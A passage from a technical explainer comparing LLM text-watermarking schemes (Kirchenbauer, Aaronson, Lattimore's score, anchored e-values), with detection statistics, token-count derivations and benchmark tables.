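Both schemes have model-agnostic detectors. The Kirchenbauer scheme changes the model's probabilities, while the Aaronson scheme leaves them alone and usually needs more text.

### Counting green tokens

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a scheme with two settings, a green share γ and a boost δ. The generator produces each token in four steps.

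1. Compute a seed from the previous token with a keyed function.
2. Use the seed to put a random share γ of the vocabulary on a green list.
3. Multiply the probability of every green token by e^δ, and rescale all probabilities so that they sum to 1.
4. Draw the token from the new probabilities.

The detector rebuilds the green lists and counts the green tokens. If G of T tokens are green, it computes

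z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above what chance would produce. The rejection region R contains every text whose z exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 4, an unrelated text passes with a probability of about 3 in 100,000.

The 200-token news texts that OPT-1.3B generated with γ = 1/2 and δ = 2 contained 159.5 green tokens on average, compared with 100 expected by chance. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, typically passages that the model had memorised from human writing.

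### A race between tokens

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, devised his scheme while on leave at OpenAI. He described the idea without the formula in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), and reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough in practice. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) gives the full procedure.

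1. From the key and the last few tokens, compute a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Output the token with the largest U^(1/p), where p is the token's probability under the model.
3. To test a text, recompute the U of each token that appears in it and add up the scores −ln(1 − U). R contains the texts whose total exceeds a threshold.

The second step chooses the token with the largest U^(1/p), which is also the token with the smallest −ln(U)/p. This quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. Since the rates sum to 1, each token is chosen with exactly its original probability p, so the scheme has no distortion.

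An improbable token is chosen only if its U is very high. A token with p = 0.01 has an average U of 0.99 when it is chosen. In unrelated text, U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the score averages 1.

Aaronson writes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that OpenAI never deployed his scheme, partly because it feared that customers would leave for a competitor. He describes Google DeepMind's watermark in Gemini as extremely similar.

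### Both schemes on a predictable source

For the source with token probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the optimum is 390 tokens at α = β = 0.01, and the counts below show how far each scheme is from it. They use normal approximations and assume fresh random numbers at every position.

With γ = 1/2, the Kirchenbauer scheme makes exactly one of the two tokens green. At δ = 2, the rare token "b" has probability 0.069 when it is green and 0.0014 when it is not, for an average of 0.035. A watermarked token is green with probability 0.534, compared with 0.5 for an unrelated token, so distinguishing watermarked text from unrelated text takes about 4,700 tokens.

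In the Aaronson scheme, the score averages 5.19 when the scheme chooses "b" and 1.006 when it chooses "a". The overall mean is 1.048, compared with 1 for unrelated text. The test needs about 10,100 tokens. It would need about 9,300 if watermarked scores varied only as much as unrelated ones, but they vary slightly more.

The Kirchenbauer scheme's lower count comes with a large distortion. The distance is 0.025 for a single token, but ε in Problem 2.1 is the distance for the whole text. An original text of 4,700 tokens contains about 47 b's and a watermarked one about 166, so the two distributions barely overlap and ε is close to 1. Someone who knows the model could notice the extra b's without the key. In ordinary prose the boost is spread over many different words, so a reader may not notice it, but the distance still grows with the length of the text.

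### The 2023 benchmark

Huang and colleagues compared their optimal watermark with existing schemes on MarkMyWords, a benchmark that includes book summaries, creative writing and news articles. They used Llama-2-7B-chat with a false positive rate of α = 0.02, and took the figures for the older schemes from the benchmark's paper. The table gives the average number of tokens needed to detect the watermark at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model's choices more random.

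| Temperature | Kirchenbauer scheme | Aaronson scheme | Optimal watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.3 | 63 | 890 | 60.5 |
| 0.7 | 77 | 190 | 24 |
| 1 | 136 | 93 | 15 |

At temperature 0, the model always picks its most probable token, so a distortion-free scheme has no randomness to use for a watermark. The Kirchenbauer scheme still works because its boost can change which token is most probable. This distortion also makes up for the low randomness at temperature 0.3, which explains the near tie there.

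The comparison is uneven because the optimal detector has the model and the prompt and looks for an exact match, while the Kirchenbauer and Aaronson detectors need neither the model nor the prompt and tolerate edits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not recommend their scheme over the others. The proof of Theorem 3.2 establishes that their scheme is optimal. They also call the results strong evidence of this, but outperforming a few other schemes cannot establish optimality.

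### Are the schemes or their tests to blame?

The theoretical gap looks worse than the benchmark. Earlier analyses of both schemes gave token counts of order 1/h² instead of ln(1/h)/h. Lattimore, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps Aaronson's way of choosing tokens and changes only the score, to

S(U) = min(1/√c, 1/√(1 − U)) − (2 − √c), with c = ln(1/α)/n,

where n is the number of tokens. The subtraction makes the average score zero for unrelated text. As before, the detector adds up the scores and compares the total with a threshold, which it can find by simulation.

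The new score helps because it gives far more weight to values of U very close to 1, which are a sign of an improbable token. Under Aaronson's score, each token raises the expected total by at most order h, while the random variation of the total grows like √n. The signal nh exceeds the noise √n only when n exceeds 1/h². Lattimore argues that the same limit applies to any sum of scores with similarly thin tails, including the one in Google DeepMind's scheme. With the new score, a rare token of probability p shifts the average by about √p. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the signal n√p then exceeds the noise √n once n exceeds 1/p.

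For general models, Lattimore measures the usable randomness at each position by

g = Σ √(p(1 − p)) over tokens with p > c, plus Σ p(1 − p)/√c over the rest.

The test detects the watermark with high probability once the sum of g over all positions exceeds a constant times √(n ln n ln(1/α)). For the two-token source, this requires on the order of ln(n) ln(1/α)/p tokens.

The matching lower bound assumes that the next-token distributions are independent draws from a common source, and that every relabelling of the vocabulary is equally likely. The second assumption expresses the detector's ignorance of the model. When both error rates are at most α, any scheme that chooses tokens one at a time then needs at least

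n ≥ min( 1/(2A), ln(1/(16α)) / (16B²) ),

where A is the average of Σ p(1 − p) over tokens with probability at most c, and B is the average of Σ √(p(1 − p)) over the others. The two bounds agree up to logarithmic and constant factors, but the constants are very loose. For the source with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the paper's theorems leave open everything from 58 tokens to about 30 billion.

A direct calculation is more informative. It can also include the best score for the Aaronson scheme, which Li and colleagues worked out in 2025. They assume that no token has a probability above 1 − Δ and find the rule that performs best in the worst case as texts grow long. The worst case is a two-token source with probabilities 1 − Δ and Δ, as Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, also show. For small Δ, the score is

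ln( U^(Δ/(1 − Δ)) + U^((1 − Δ)/Δ) ),

the logarithm of how much more likely a given U is in watermarked text than in unrelated text. If Δ matches the source, no other test that sees only the U values of the tokens in the text can do better.

| Tokens needed at α = β = 0.01 | Rare token 1% | Rare token 0.1% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal watermark | 390 | 3,911 | 10 times |
| Aaronson scheme, Li's score | 5,300 | 56,000 | 11 times |
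| Aaronson scheme, Lattimore's score | 6,200 | 80,000 | 13 times |
| Aaronson scheme, original score | 10,100 | 435,000 | 43 times |
| Kirchenbauer scheme | 4,700 | 417,000 | 89 times |

Growth proportional to 1/h² would mean a fiftyfold increase between the two columns. For the Aaronson scheme, this growth evidently comes from the original score, since replacing that score with either alternative brings the growth close to the optimum. For the Kirchenbauer scheme, the growth is even faster than 1/h² here, because the surplus of green tokens shrinks in proportion to p, and p falls faster than h.

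Even with better scores, a gap of more than a factor of ten remains. Su and colleagues prove that, for every distortion-free scheme, a watermarked token provides h nats of evidence on average to a detector that has the model's probabilities and all the keyed numbers. For the 0.99 source, h is 0.056 nats. The U of the chosen token alone provides 0.0022 nats, or 4% of that. A detector with the model could rerun the race and require a match at every position, which again takes only 459 tokens.

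Lattimore's paper has no formal experiments. He reports that the new score did better than Aaronson's in brief tests on artificial sources like this one, but slightly worse on real language.

### When the choices come in bursts

In real text, unlike the two-token source, some positions offer several good words and many offer only one. Lattimore considers a model with a fair choice between two tokens at a small fraction p of positions and only one possible token at the rest. Detection with either score then takes on the order of 1/p² tokens, and so on the order of 1/h². His lower bound implies that no blind detector can improve on this order if the generator works token by token.

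If every hundredth token is a fair choice and the rest are forced, Aaronson's score needs about 870,000 tokens at α = β = 0.01, and Lattimore's needs about five million. The forced tokens add noise to the total but no signal, and they add more noise under Lattimore's score because its tails are heavier.

The 2023 theory shows that the detector's lack of information about the model is not the only cause. Nine fair choices spread over 900 tokens give 512 equally likely texts. The model-agnostic region of Theorem 3.10 is a random 1% of all possible texts, so the probability that it contains none of these 512 is 0.99^512, or 0.6%. A provider that generated whole drafts until one fell into the region would therefore miss fewer than 1% of texts at 900 tokens. Lattimore's lower bound does not apply because this provider chooses the whole text at once.

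Generating a hundred drafts for every answer takes a lot of compute, and a single edit would destroy the match. Lattimore suggests giving the detector a rough surrogate model to identify the forced positions, so that the detector can ignore them. In the example, Aaronson's score would then need about 97 fair choices, or 9,700 tokens.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

All these tests fix the length of the text in advance. If a detector instead checks after every token and stops at the first result beyond the threshold, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Towards Anytime-Valid Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with e-values.

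An e-value is like the payoff of a bet against the null hypothesis. The detector starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each token by a factor that averages at most 1 if the text is unrelated to the key. For such text, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The detector can therefore check after every token and stop when the wealth reaches 1/α.

The scheme uses a smaller open model as an anchor. Keyed random numbers draw a token s from the anchor's distribution p₀, and the generator outputs s as often as it can without changing its own model's distribution. Let r be the permitted difference between the two models, measured as the sum of |q − p₀| over the N tokens of the vocabulary, where q is the original model's probability. The best factor is

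- (1 − r/2)/p₀(s) if the text's token is s;
- r/(2(N − 1)p₀(s)) if it is not.

For any given token, these factors average exactly 1 over the random draw of s, so the limit on false alarms holds for every unrelated text, as in the 2023 definition. The 2026 paper requires this only for text close to the anchor's distribution.

For the two-token source with a perfect anchor and r = 0, each matching "a" multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99 and each matching "b" multiplies it by 100, so the first "b" ends the test at α = 0.01. The test takes 99 tokens on average and never more than 459. A detector that has to fix the length in advance needs 390 tokens for every text.

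In general, the expected stopping time is about ln(1/α)/J for very small α, where J is the anchor's entropy minus a penalty that grows with r. The paper presents the resulting rate, ln(1/α)/h, as an improvement on the 2023 rate, which has an extra ln(1/h). But for a two-token vocabulary and very small α, Theorem 3.14 already gave the same rate.

The experiments again used Llama-2-7B-chat and MarkMyWords at α = 0.02, with Phi-3-mini as the anchor. This time the texts were altered by misspellings, synonym swaps, paraphrasing and translation before detection, so the counts can't be compared with those from 2023. SEAL, a 2025 scheme from mostly the same group, uses the same kind of anchor with a different test.

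| Temperature | Kirchenbauer scheme | Aaronson scheme | SEAL | Anchored e-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 112.5 | over half missed | 106 | 97 |
| 0.7 | 145 | over half missed | 84.5 | 72 |
| 1 | 317 | 240.5 | 133 | 97.5 |

The savings over SEAL are 8.5%, 14.8% and 26.7%, but the abstract gives 13–15%. Part of the advantage may come from how the comparison handles early stopping. The other tests had to meet a stricter limit at every token. At token k the limit was α/(k(k + 1)), which is about two in a million at token 100. A test at one fixed length would not need this correction.

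The theory also requires every token's probability under the anchor to exceed r. The experiments set r to 0.3, which a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens cannot satisfy because its least likely token has a probability of at most 1/32,000. The experiments apparently sort tokens into two groups first, but even then the condition fails wherever the next token is predictable. In those cases, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the formula for the stopping time does not apply.

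Su and colleagues apply e-values to the Aaronson scheme, which needs no anchor. Their detector uses only the U values of the tokens in the text. On the 0.99 source, these provide at most 0.0022 nats per token, so even the best e-value based on them would take about 2,100 tokens on average to reach α = 0.01.
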